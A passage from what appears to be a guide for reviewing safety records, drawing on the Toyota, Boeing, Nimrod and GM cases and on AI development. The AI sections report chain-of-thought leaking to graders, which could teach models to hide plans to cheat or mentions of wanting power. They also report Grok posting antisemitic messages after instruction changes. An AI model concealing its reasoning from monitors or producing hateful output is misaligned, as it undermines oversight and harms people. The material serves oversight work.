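Toyota also gave NASA a figure for the maximum size of the stack, the memory in which a program keeps track of functions it has started but not finished. If the stack outgrows its space, it overwrites whatever is stored next to it. The Camry's stack had 4,096 bytes, and Toyota had used an analysis tool to calculate that the program would need at most 1,688 of them, or 41%.

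According to its manual, the tool did not work on programs with recursion, in which a function calls itself, directly or through other functions. The Camry's program had recursion in three places. Toyota answered that it had made the stack more than twice as large as the prediction, and that testing had shown no overflow. It reasoned that an overflow would probably corrupt memory, and that the corruption would cause misbehaviour that triggered the watchdog timer, a circuit that restarts the computer when its software stops signalling to it. No restart had occurred in testing. NASA's software team reported this argument and said it rested on an assumption.

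Barr put the true figure at 94%, or about 3,850 bytes, not counting recursion. He writes that Toyota's analysis missed function calls made through pointers, about 350 library and assembly-language functions, and the space the operating system uses when it switches between tasks. He also found that the watchdog could not detect the death of most tasks. If he is right, the absence of restarts was weak evidence that the stack had never overflowed.

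NASA's team did catch one mistake of the same kind. Toyota had reported that recursion could occur no more than once on any path through the code. The team traced one function's calls and found that it recursed twice, which Toyota's engineers confirmed. The team did not have time to analyse the remaining recursion. It also counted at least 105 places where the code broke one of Toyota's own coding rules. Tracing the code allowed the team to correct a false statement about the program, but in the same months it passed on a false statement about the chip.

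### What remained in dispute

NASA's engineers did not find that the electronics had caused unintended acceleration in Toyotas, but they wrote that the lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur". In the U.S. Department of Transportation's announcement, NASA's Michael Kirsch likewise said that NASA had found no evidence of an electronic cause. IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System* reports that Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood went further, telling the public that there was no electronic cause for high-speed unintended acceleration in Toyotas, "Period".

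In October 2013 the Oklahoma jury awarded $3 million to the driver and to the estate of her passenger. Toyota settled before the jury could consider punitive damages. According to Koopman, it still disputed in 2014 that its throttle system was flawed. Toyota's expert had testified that no realistic fault explained the crash and that the fail-safes would catch any realistic failure. Barr conceded that he could not identify the specific defect with complete certainty, though he thought an undetected task death more likely than not.

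Barr and Koopman both testified for the people suing Toyota, and Koopman had not seen the source code himself, so their opinion on the cause of the crash deserves some caution. The statements about EDAC and the stack are easier to settle because anyone with the chip and the code can check them. Barr writes that Toyota's expert had not rebutted his work on either, although that is again his own account. A reviewer needs the same check on the chip whether or not somebody at Toyota misled NASA on purpose, though that question matters a great deal morally and legally.

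### Reasoning that reached the graders

Many language models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. During reinforcement learning, a program or another model grades a model's attempts at a task, and training makes highly graded behaviour more likely. Some developers want the grader to receive the answer without the reasoning, because a model that is marked down for writing out a plan to cheat may learn to cheat without writing down the plan. People can then learn less by reading its reasoning.

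A developer might therefore want to claim in a safety case that the graders never received the reasoning. Whether this is true depends on what text the training code passed to each grader, and at Anthropic and OpenAI that code did something the developers had not intended.

This account of Anthropic's errors comes from *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. In training Claude Mythos Preview, the model's chain of thought (CoT) reached the reward function in about 8% of episodes. The same error had affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and nobody had noticed. Anthropic had first found a separate error in the training of Opus 4.6, which exposed the chain of thought in under 0.01% of episodes, mostly near the end.

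An older model, Opus 4, also had its reasoning exposed, but Redwood attributes this to unclear priorities at Anthropic about whether to avoid it. Anthropic may not have had a settled decision for Opus 4's code to depart from, so a reviewer who found a decision record saying "we keep reasoning out of the reward" would have to check its date.

Redwood argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process after finding the first technical error. It estimates that one person could have noticed the larger error, in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, in a few hours, and that a fairly reliable process for catching such errors before training would have taken a couple of weeks. It guesses, in what it labels wild speculation, that many groups were building training tasks in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them. Redwood also praises Anthropic for disclosing the errors, and points out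 that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on the reasoning being informative. The company's argument therefore depended little on the mistaken belief, though other arguments will sometimes depend more on such beliefs.

OpenAI built an automated scan for past training runs and found its own case, in which some graders, themselves language models, had received the reasoning of the models they graded. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had handled 1.5% of the recorded attempts. OpenAI then checked for harm and found that access to the reasoning made no easily measured difference to the grades, and that its score for how much a reader can learn from the reasoning stayed fairly constant. It repeated the training of another affected model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and again saw no effect on the score.

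OpenAI showed a draft of these findings to Redwood Research, whose *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* is mostly favourable. The reviewer judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining worry is about effects too small for OpenAI's measurements to detect. For example, if a model mentioned wanting power in 0.1% of the affected attempts and the grader marked down only those, the model might learn to stop mentioning it while the overall score hardly changed.

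OpenAI's staff told Redwood that they thought this unlikely but could not share their reasons. The amount of training, which affects how much a weak pressure can do, is commercially sensitive. The reviewer found OpenAI's case very reasonable if one assumes the best about the missing information, and "absolutely not convincing" if one assumes the worst. Outside assessors of AI companies often have to make judgments with such information missing.

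### Writing the record as a testable statement

A reviewer can start by rewriting the record as a statement about a particular artefact and deciding in advance what would prove it false. "We protect memory against corruption" is too vague to prove false. The table gives more specific versions of four statements.

| What the record or the developer states | Testable statement | What would refute it |
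|---|---|---|
| The memory has EDAC | The main processor in a production 2005 Camry corrects any single flipped bit | An engineer flips a bit and the wrong value stays |
| The program uses less than half of the stack | The program in that car never needs more than 2,048 bytes, counting recursion and the operating system | An engineer fills the stack with a known pattern, runs the program, and finds more than 2,048 bytes overwritten |
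| Reasoning stays out of the reward | In this training run, no grader's input contained text from the model's reasoning | One grader input that contains it |
| The language model will not edit the medication block (Record 17) | In the released version, the code adds the block after its last call to the language model | A later call that includes the block |

Rewriting alone often exposes a gap. To write the second row, somebody has to ask whether the 41% included recursion, and the answer is in the tool's manual. The third row covers every grader in the run, including any that a contractor or another team built, so a reviewer would want a list of them before continuing.

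She then needs evidence from the artefact, as close as possible to what ran. A setting called "hide reasoning" in a training configuration is better evidence than a decision record, but one group's code might ignore the setting. The exact text that each grader received is better still. If the developer kept only the grades, nobody can check the statement afterwards, so a reviewer who expects to check it should ask the developer, before training begins, to log that text.

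### How many samples to read

A large training run has far too many episodes for anyone to read, so the reviewer has to take a sample. If a fault affects a fraction p of the episodes and she reads n of them at random, the chance that she meets at least one faulty episode is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 8% of episodes contain the fault, the chance that 100 samples are all clean is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%, so she will catch the fault 99.98% of the time. Redwood suggested a sample of this size for Anthropic. That many samples would be almost useless for catching the smaller error.

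| Share of episodes with the fault | Chance that 100 random samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8%, as for Mythos Preview | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1.5%, as for GPT-5.4 Thinking | 78% | 199 |
| 0.01%, the upper limit for Anthropic's smaller error | 1% | About 30,000 |

For rare faults, the number of samples needed for a 95% chance is roughly 3 divided by the share of faulty episodes.

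These figures assume that she recognises a faulty episode when she reads one. Redwood makes the same point, and thinks that 100 samples would have worked at Anthropic only if somebody had clearly told the inspector that keeping the reasoning out was an objective. If she overlooks half of the exposures, the fault is in effect half as common, and her chance of finding the 1.5% fault in 100 samples drops from 78% to 53%.

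Auditors can read far fewer episodes if they know where faults tend to occur. Anthropic's smaller error fell mostly near the end of training. If it had fallen entirely within the last 1% of episodes, it would have affected 1% of them, and sampling about 300 of them would have given a 95% chance of finding it, compared with 30,000 from the whole run. Redwood also recommends extra auditing of late training because that stage may have more influence on the finished model.

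A reader's comment under Redwood's post quotes a statement that the larger error occurred only in office tasks, tasks using a graphical computer interface, and a small set of science and engineering problems. A reviewer who read a few episodes from every type of task would probably have found it even faster than one who sampled at random. But she can only do this once there are episodes to read, and Redwood notes that a developer may not have a representative set of tasks before the first full training run.

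### Scanning every episode

A program can check far more episodes than a person. The simplest scan searches each grader's input for passages from the model's reasoning. It could miss reasoning that the code had shortened or reworded, so Redwood proposes a test that would catch that too. The developer takes a recorded attempt, changes only the reasoning, and has it graded again. If the grade changes, the reasoning must be reaching the grader. Some graders give slightly different grades each time, so the developer also grades unchanged attempts twice and looks for changes larger than the differences between those repeat grades.

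The two scans complement each other. A text search works even when the grader ignores the reasoning, a case the changed-reasoning test would miss. A developer willing to pay for the computing could run either scan on every episode of a training run, and a fault in 0.01% of episodes would then no longer be hard to find.

Whoever writes the scan may make a mistake, and a report that the scan found nothing can be wrong in the same ways as any other record about an artefact. A reviewer can ask the developer to plant a few leaks and show that the scan finds them. She should also ask which runs and graders the scan covered.

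### Signed links between records and artefacts

Even if the check succeeds, the reviewer still has to know that the developer ran it on the version people will use. Software engineers solve this with hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different string. A digital signature lets anyone confirm that the holder of a secret key approved the file and that nobody has altered it since.

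Several existing schemes apply this to building software. With in-toto, whoever carries out a step signs a statement listing the hashes of the step's input and output files. The project's owner signs a plan of which steps should happen and who may perform them, and a program checks the statements against the plan. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, grades how trustworthy the account of a build is. At its higher levels, the build service signs the account so a developer cannot easily forge it. Model signing covers the files of a trained model, including the weights. A hospital could use it to confirm that the weights it received are the ones the company released.

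For a training run, the useful links are to the grading code, the configuration and the data. If the training system itself records their hashes when the run starts, a reviewer who has read the grading code can confirm that the run used the same code. A hash of the finished weights doesn't help with this, because nobody can tell from the weights whether a grader received the reasoning, and few reviewers could afford to repeat the training to find out.

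Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* extends the method from files to safety claims. In the Composable Assurance Framework, developers write each claim as a "formal safety assertion" with six parts: the property, a description in words, the metric, the measured value, the context, and the evidence, which includes a hash of the artefact. One example records an image classifier's robustness score of 0.85 against a particular attack and ties it to that exact model. The release system can then block any version whose assertions don't meet the company's policy.

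The framework also has rules for working out new assertions from old ones. Zhao illustrates them with a chatbot that answers questions from a collection of documents. The developers start with 8,000 documents that are 95% accurate and add 2,000 that are 80% accurate. The framework calculates the accuracy of the merged collection:

(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) ÷ 10,000 = 0.92

It attaches this 92% to the new collection without anyone rechecking a document. The average is correct if the two starting figures are, but a reader who finds it beside a hash could easily mistake it for a measurement. It is also a poor guide to the accuracy of the chatbot's answers. Later in the example, the chatbot's factual error rate rises from 2% to 5%, probably because users have begun to ask about topics the documents cover badly. Live monitoring detects this, and the system returns to an earlier version.

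Another assertion in the example is that training went properly, which is tested by checking that the model's error on held-back data stayed below a set limit for the last ten passes through the training data. A run in which the graders received the reasoning could easily pass, because the test doesn't check what the graders received.

Zhao writes that the evidence field guarantees verifiability, which claims too much. The hash establishes which artefact an assertion is about, but the reviewer still has to find out whether the assertion is true. In the robustness example, the supporting log appears only as a file path with no hash, so somebody could alter the log without breaking the link. Zhao accepts that the framework works best for evidence that is certain and easy to quantify, and suggests signed expert reviews for the rest.

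Toyota could have signed a statement, tied to the hash of the Camry's program, that the main processor had EDAC. The signature would have been valid and the hash would have matched even though the memory had no EDAC. But NASA would have had proof of who made the statement and when, and Koopman could have described it without the word "apparently".

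## Recognising reasons written afterwards, outdated records and one-sided files

The statement that the Camry's main memory had error correction was false from the start. Records can also mislead a reviewer when every sentence was true when written. The team may have worked out its reasons after making the decision, the system may have changed since the record was written, or the people who compiled the file may have left out whatever counted against them.

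### Reasons written afterwards

Some engineers recommend tidying up the history of a design. In *A Rational Design Process*, Parnas and Clements (1986) told software designers to fake a rational process. They thought nobody would ever derive a program step by step from its requirements, because customers don't know exactly what they want, designers learn things halfway through that force them to backtrack, and some projects start because somebody wants to try out a favourite idea. But they argued that a team can still write the documents it would have produced if it had worked rationally. If a later change makes a design document wrong, they said, the team should rewrite it, and every document that follows from it, "to look as if the change had been the original design".

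Parnas and Clements had maintainers in mind. A programmer who has to fix the software in five years wants to know how it works, and an account of every wrong turn would slow her down. They compare this to mathematics, where people publish a polished proof instead of the first one they found, because readers care about whether the theorem is true. They also report that, years later, testers still relied on one requirements document written this way to choose their tests.

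The comparison with mathematics doesn't hold for a safety reviewer. A reader can check a published proof line by line without knowing how anyone discovered it, but a reviewer can rarely check a whole design that way, and part of her confidence comes from how the team worked. Rewriting the document removes the order of events and the mistakes the team corrected. It also removes old doubts, because designers should mark missing information but delete the mark once they have the information.

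Parnas and Clements recommend faking a rational design process, but they still want the team to record every alternative it considered, along with the reasons for considering and rejecting it. A file without rejected options therefore falls short of even their standard.

A list of rejected options can still omit what the team learned by trying them. In Record 17, the team wrote that it had "considered" letting the model write the medication list and having a second model check it. Suppose the team had actually built that version, run it for a month and abandoned it because the second model kept missing wrong insulin doses. The sentence would still be true, but the reviewer would want to know about the failure. The model still mentions medicines in its own part of the letter, and the failure would suggest that a second model may not catch its errors there.

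When a record was written also matters. Record 17 was strong evidence that the team knew about the dose errors by March 2026 only because the reviewer thought it very unlikely that the record was written later. If she puts the chance that a team that hadn't known would have such a record at 30% instead of 2%, her confidence that the team knew rises from 50% to only 76%, instead of 98%.

### Reasons written by a language model

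A team that kept no records can now have a language model write them from its code. The model has to infer the reasons, and it will usually produce plausible ones.

In *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) tested five language models on 100 architecture problems from GitHub and Stack Overflow. They compared the models' reasons for each decision with human experts' reasons. The models recovered between 63% and 72% of the human reasons, depending on the prompting method. Only about 27% of the reasons the models wrote matched a human one, but the researchers judged around two thirds of the additional reasons helpful and only a few per cent misleading.

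This is a good result for a programmer trying to understand a design, but the helpful extra reasons are a problem for a reviewer. They may be excellent reasons for the decision that nobody on the team thought of, in which case they are no evidence of what the team knew or considered. The 27% doesn't measure how often the models invent reasons, since the human experts may have left out some of their own. A private project could also be harder than these public problems, because its real reasons may include a deadline or a contract that left no trace in the code.

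When a model drafted the record, the reviewer should ask what sources it had. A model working from the transcript of a design meeting may write a fuller record than an engineer would have. If the model had only the code, its record is a guess about the past, and the team should label it as one.

### What repository timestamps can show

Reviewers can check when each record entered the repository, where the team's version control software keeps its code and documents. Most teams use Git, which gives each saved change, or commit, two dates: when somebody wrote the change and when somebody last placed it in the history. Both dates normally come from the clock on that person's computer, but anyone can set them to any value.

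The order of the commits is harder to fake. Each commit's hash depends on the hash of the one before, so inserting a record into last year's history changes every later hash, and anyone with an older copy can see the difference. But if the company holds all the copies, outsiders may not notice. The reviewer gets better evidence from a third party with no stake in the answer, such as a hosting company that logged when it received the record, or a time-stamping service that signed the file's hash and the date.

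A reliable timestamp proves only that the text existed by that date. Record 17 could have a reliable timestamp of 3 March 2026 and still give reasons that somebody thought up on 2 March for code finished in January. Comparing the record with the code's first commit would expose this. A late timestamp doesn't prove that the reasons are false, since a careful engineer may have copied them from meeting notes.

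Some other signs should make a reviewer suspicious:

- Many records arrived within a few days of each other, shortly before an audit.
- A record mentions something nobody could have known on its date, such as the name of a later model version.
- Every rejected option is obviously bad, and everything the team predicted came true.
- The team has nothing else from the period, such as abandoned code, a failed test or a message in which somebody disagrees.

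Each of these can have an innocent explanation. It often helps to ask two of the engineers, separately, what they tried first.

### Outdated records

Boeing made a flight control function on its 737 MAX airliner much more powerful after writing the safety assessment. The function, MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), pushed the aircraft's nose down in certain conditions by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The assessment assumed that MCAS would move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016, during flight testing, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also act again after a pilot had corrected it. On one flight in October 2018 and another in March 2019, wrong readings from a single sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

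*Timeline of Activities Leading to the Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 Aircraft* (2020), a report by the US Transportation Department's inspector general, describes who knew about the increase. Boeing did not send the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, any certification documents that detailed it. The FAA's flight test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the staff responsible for approving the level of pilot training said they did not. So the correct figure had reached the FAA, while some of the people who most needed it were still working from the old description.

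Boeing also argued to regulators that the function's good performance on a military tanker was sufficient evidence, according to *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), an essay on what AI developers could learn from past disasters. The version on the MAX differed in important ways, and Boeing did not tell pilots about the differences.

A reviewer who read only the safety assessment would have found nothing wrong with it, because 0.6 degrees looks just as convincing after the change as before. A reviewer has to start from the product as it is now. For each fact the safety argument depends on, she asks what could have changed and looks up the current state somewhere other than the record. For Record 17, she might proceed as follows.

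| What the team wrote | What could have changed | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| The prescribing system holds the list that the ward doctor approved | The hospital now lets other staff amend the list after approval | The hospital's procedures and the system's access settings |
| The language model will not edit the block | A programmer added a last step in which the model shortens long letters | The released code |
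| The model sometimes dropped a medicine in trial drafts | The supplier replaced the model | The model version logged with recent letters |

The first row needs particular attention, because the company may not hear about a change that the hospital makes. Systems also drift away from their records even when nobody changes the design. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, from Britain's Military Aviation Authority, describes such a case. The safety case for the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft that first flew with the Royal Air Force in 1969, treated the insulation around pipes carrying very hot air as a protection against fire. By then the insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places, and was missing from some stretches of pipe.

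Other warning signs are quicker to check. An outdated record often gives a limit without naming the version it applies to, or concerns code that programmers have edited many times since the record was written. A project that has run for years without superseding any decision has probably stopped maintaining its decision records.

Parnas and Clements give the better advice here, which would have required Boeing to correct the assessment, and everything based on it, as soon as the limit changed. The rule against rewriting accepted decision records preserves the history, but readers must work out what still holds. A company can keep both a current description, which it corrects with every change, and a set of dated records, which it does not edit.

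### The Nimrod safety case

Nimrod aircraft XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a hot pipe, most likely after overflowing during air-to-air refuelling. The safety case should have identified this danger. It had taken nearly four years and more than £400,000 to produce, according to the official inquiry, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

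The executive summary of *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an inquiry by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, describes how the paperwork failed. It is reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". These groups overlapped, and the fire hazard from the hot pipe was in both. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished and deliberately did not disclose how much work remained. The Ministry of Defence's project team later classed the fire hazard as "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed the work off without having read any of BAE Systems' reports.

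Parts of the safety case were false, including a claim about a fire suppression system that did not exist. The open hazards were in the reports, but people didn't look for them because nearly everyone involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of successful flying was "safe anyway", and that they were writing down something they already knew.

That assumption also affected what they counted as evidence. The safety case put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours. According to the Military Aviation Authority, the fleet actually had about 30 such leaks a year in 1988 and one a fortnight by 2006. The mechanics who repaired the aircraft could have corrected the estimate, but Haddon-Cave (2017) said in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that none of the staff at the Nimrod's home base had helped to write the safety case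 and very few knew it existed.

In the same speech he complained that people writing military safety cases generally argued that equipment was safe when they should have been looking for ways it might not be, and that auditors checked the process more than the substance. He wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "Risk Cases", and called them invaluable when people use them properly.

### Confirmation bias and the search for defeaters

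Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reached a harsher conclusion in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), which criticised safety cases as a basis for regulation. She summarised her objections in a 2014 mailing-list discussion, *NYTimes*. People tend to notice evidence for what they already believe, so a team that sets out to argue that its system is safe will probably find support for that conclusion. Reviewers have the same bias, so they can't be counted on to correct it. She thought that unless someone finds a way to combat the bias, regulators would do better to use past experience to prescribe what developers must do.

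Other engineers on the list objected, and Leveson (2014) answered that a required process avoids the problem because developers don't choose which information to send to the regulator. This is an advantage, and it would have made the fuel leaks harder to pass over. But people following a required process still choose test cases and decide what counts as a failure. A regulator also needs past experience to write good requirements, and there is little of it for a product like the discharge assistant. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who have worked on safety cases for years, reject some objections to such cases but accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk.

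Their supporters' main answer is to make somebody look for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim, or the step from evidence to claim, might be wrong. The developer has to write down these doubts and then deal with each one or admit that it can't.

Teams often record defeaters badly. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, reviewed 46 papers and derived 16 criteria for doing it better, such as stating how somebody discovered the defeater, why the team dismissed it if it did, and what risk remains after a fix. They turned the criteria into a one-page form with six questions. A card for the discharge assistant might contain these entries:

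| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What? | Claim: the medication block in a signed letter matches the prescribing system. Defeater: a doctor changes a prescription after the assistant has drafted the letter |
| Why? | The company compared only letters that doctors signed within ten minutes, so its test could hardly have revealed the problem |
| Who? | A ward pharmacist, from experience |
| When? | On the day of discharge, especially when blood results arrive late |
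| Where? | The code that fills the block, on wards that draft letters in the morning |
| How? | The assistant will refresh the block when the doctor signs. Remaining risk: the prescribing system may be offline at that moment |

The "Why?" entry is the most useful one for a reviewer because it explains how a serious fault could exist despite a perfect test result and gives her something to check.

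Gohar and colleagues tried the form on a drone's collision avoidance system and on a circuit made of DNA, and published 12 more cards from seven systems. The drone card describes how the sensors can disagree in glare or partial cloud, which makes the drone switch between avoiding an object and ignoring it. The safety argument relied on the assumption that several sensors would make detection more reliable, but badly calibrated sensors can reinforce each other's errors. Although the card is detailed, it still needs to be read critically, because it counts delays of more than 1.5 seconds as a breach of a two-second limit without explaining how.

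These examples show that people can fill in the form for very different systems. Gohar and colleagues have not yet run a study with users, so nobody knows whether teams with cards find more defeaters, or whether reviewers who read them make better decisions. The form helps people describe a doubt they already have. To find doubts, the discharge company would have to talk to pharmacists, read incident reports and build test patients designed to make the product fail.

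A company can also game the exercise by listing minor defeaters, resolving them all and leaving out the serious ones, so that its file looks as if it had survived tough criticism. Gohar and colleagues call this "defeater hacking". Appointing an official critic may not prevent it. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which a devil's advocate had little effect when the dissent was not authentic. They add that critics need access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 after managers launched it despite engineers' repeated warnings against launching in the cold.

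A reviewer can look for one-sidedness without knowing much about the technology. She can count the hazards that are still open, ask who closed the others and on what grounds, and check whether anything in the file comes from people who use or maintain the product. She can also look for gaps in the numbering. If the discharge company's 40 decision records are numbered from 1 to 57, she should ask for the other 17. She should ask more questions about a file in which every test passed and every defeater turned out to be harmless than about one with a few unsolved problems.

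### Records that people use

Despite these problems, Kroll and colleagues consider documentation a necessary part of a working safety process. They value traceability, the links that let a reader follow a system's behaviour back to the requirements and decisions behind it, because investigators need those links to find out how a system got into a dangerous state. But documentation is not sufficient, and its existence does not show that the process works.

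Kroll and colleagues reason that a document has no effect until people use it to make a decision, such as whether to release a product or how to respond to an incident. If a team fills in forms afterwards to satisfy a requirement, the forms can become what the accounting scholar Michael Power called "expensive but meaningless rituals". Kroll and colleagues think a large volume of irrelevant and incorrect documents can even be worse than none. Much of their evidence comes from disasters, so it shows that documentation can fail but gives little indication of how often. They say that whether documents about AI systems improve how people handle risk is a question for research.

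To check whether the records ever changed anything, a reviewer can ask the discharge company for an example of a decision record, an open hazard or a defeater delaying a release or altering the design. The company might show her that it held back a version in May because a pharmacist had pointed out the late prescription changes, and support this with the messages, the code change and the repeated test. This would be some evidence that people at the company read their own records.

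## Reading a changelog to see which version the evidence covers

By the time a reviewer reads a test result, the company has usually changed the system. In assurance, a changelog is mainly useful for deciding whether an old test or analysis still applies to the released version.

### From the tested version to the released one

Suppose the discharge company ran its 12,000 tests on version 3.0 of the assistant, and hospitals now use version 3.4. The reviewer starts by confirming both version numbers, the first from the test report and the second from the logs of recent letters. If nobody knows which version the testers used, the results can't support a claim about version 3.4.

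Then she lists every change between the two versions. She starts with the changelog, but it is incomplete, so she compares it with the edits in version control and asks the company what could have changed outside the code.

Each change needs a change impact analysis, a documented judgement of which safety claims and tests the change affects. The company writes it and the reviewer checks it. The company looks for claims that depend on whatever changed, and for tests that exercised it. It also has to ask whether the change could cause a harm that no existing test would detect, which is more difficult and easier to forget.

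Finally, the company reruns the affected tests or stops citing them. If it keeps an old result, it should write down why the change could not have affected that result.

| Change since version 3.0 | What it could affect | What to do with the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The letter no longer repeats an allergy that appears twice in the notes | The code might merge two allergies with similar names, such as penicillin and penicillamine | Rerun the allergy tests and add patients with similar-sounding allergies |
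| The model's instructions now ask for a letter of at most one page | Anything the model writes, since it may drop findings to save space | Rerun every test of the model's text |
| The company removed the option to attach scans | The tests of attachments | Retire them |
| The letter has a new hospital logo | The page layout | Keep the other results, after checking that the medication block still prints in full |

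The FDA asks device makers for the outcome of this exercise in their version history, and carmakers have their own rules for software updates.

In ordinary software, an engineer can often trace which parts of the program use the code she edited, and argue that the rest will behave as before. Nobody can yet do this reliably for a language model. A new sentence in its instructions could alter anything it writes, so the sensible default is to rerun every test that involves the model's text. Record 17 could save the company some of this work. If the code does add the medication block after its last call to the model, a new model can't change the doses in the block, and the old comparison of blocks with the prescribing system still counts as evidence.

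### What counts as a change

The number 3.4 probably refers to the company's own code, which is only part of what determines a letter. A change to any of the following could also make a test result out of date:

- the model's weights, if the company trains the model further
- the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before anything from the user
- the tools the model can call, such as a search of blood results, and the descriptions that explain them to the model
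- filters that block or alter what goes into the model or comes out
- retrieval data, meaning the documents that the system searches and passes to the model
- sampling settings, which control how much chance enters the model's choice of words
- the supplier's model, which may change while its name stays the same.

Safety results depend on the whole configuration, including filters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), a safety report on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, gives results for Opus 4 on harmful requests with and without an extra set of safeguards. The share of harmless responses was 98.43% without them and 98.76% with them, but on the requests about biology, the safeguards blocked every harmful response. A reviewer who looked only at the overall score might conclude that removing the safeguards would barely matter.

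In March 2025, OpenAI released an improved GPT-4o to programmers as the newest snapshot under the existing name "chatgpt-4o-latest". It planned to bring the improvements to a dated model some weeks later. A company whose code requested "chatgpt-4o-latest" would have received a different model without changing its code. Requesting a dated model avoids this, at least until the supplier withdraws that model.

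Outsiders often can't see changes to the system prompt either. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), Anthropic and xAI published prompts for their chatbots, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not for their most capable systems. Anthropic had also promised to log changes to its prompts, but the published versions left out the descriptions of the model's tools. The updates also did not apply to the service other companies build on, so the discharge company would need to log its own prompt.

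### Two ignition switches with one part number

General Motors (GM) lost years in a safety investigation because two different parts had the same part number. In the Chevrolet Cobalt and some other cars, the ignition key could turn too easily from "Run" to "Accessory" while the car was moving. The engine then stalled, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash.

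GM hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to find out why it had taken so long to recall the cars. In *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014), he told a Senate subcommittee that a single engineer had approved an ignition switch far below GM's own specification. In 2006 the same engineer approved a stronger switch and kept the old part number. No paperwork accompanied the change, according to Fortune (2014). McSwain Engineering (2014), in slides filed with a House committee, compared a 2005 switch with a new replacement. The replacement's plunger, which holds the key in position, was apparently 1.6 millimetres longer, and turning the key out of "Run" took nearly twice as much force.

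MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) reports that one GM investigator noticed the airbag problems stopped after the 2007 model year and wondered whether somebody had changed the switch. The switch's engineer denied it when asked in 2009, and later claimed not to remember the change. The investigators could not explain why cars with supposedly identical switches had such different accident records. They learned why in 2013, after an expert hired by a plaintiff's lawyer took the switches apart and compared them. GM took another ten months to recall the Cobalt.

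Valukas found many other failures at GM that a new part number would not have fixed, including engineers who did not understand that the airbags depended on the key's position. But in his report, as quoted by Automotive News Europe (2014), he considered it "highly likely" that investigators would have finished much sooner if they had known about the change.

The change to the switch was an improvement. An unrecorded fix hides the fact that older versions still have the fault, though a developer may think a fix needs less paperwork than a new feature. The accident data were right when the parts records were wrong. Similarly, if doctors suddenly start correcting twice as many of the assistant's letters on a day with no changelog entry, the reviewer should suspect an unlisted change and ask the supplier about its model.

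### Grok's published instructions

xAI publishes the system prompts of its chatbot Grok on GitHub, with a history of edits. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler", and the public edit history only partly explained why.

The history contains one suspicious edit. xAI told Grok to treat subjective viewpoints from the media as biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. PolitiFact dates the edit to the 4 July weekend, while Fortune (2025) dates it to the Monday after. Anyone reading the prompts on 8 July, when the posts were spreading, would naturally have blamed this edit.

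xAI blamed something else. It explained, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports, that late on 7 July an update to another part of the code had brought a set of deprecated instructions back into use. They stayed active for 16 hours. xAI experimented with the instructions to see which ones mattered, and singled out three. In one, it told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that this text does not appear in the history of the published prompts. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, added that xAI updated the public copy by hand and should make it update automatically.

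So outsiders could not use the history to confirm xAI's explanation or find out when xAI first used the line. The public edit may have contributed too. xAI's experiments are a better kind of evidence than guessing from the wording, but the company was investigating itself. A reviewer would need a log of the full text the model received with each request to settle the question.

The other two lines that xAI blamed look harmless. xAI had told Grok to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. In a statement that Willison reproduces, xAI said these instructions led Grok to reinforce hate speech already in a thread. A reviewer who judged the lines by length or apparent seriousness would probably have approved both. Running the assistant on hostile threads before and after the edit would be a better check.

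The New York Times also tested how Grok's answers shifted as xAI edited its prompts. Many of the edits were short phrases. The Decoder reports that by 11 July the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, although its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left.

A complete public history can still be useful. After xAI found that Grok 4 was searching for Elon Musk's opinions before giving its own, the company changed the prompt, and on 15 July Willison could link to the exact edit. Anyone can therefore see what xAI tried, though they still have to test whether the edit worked.

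### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

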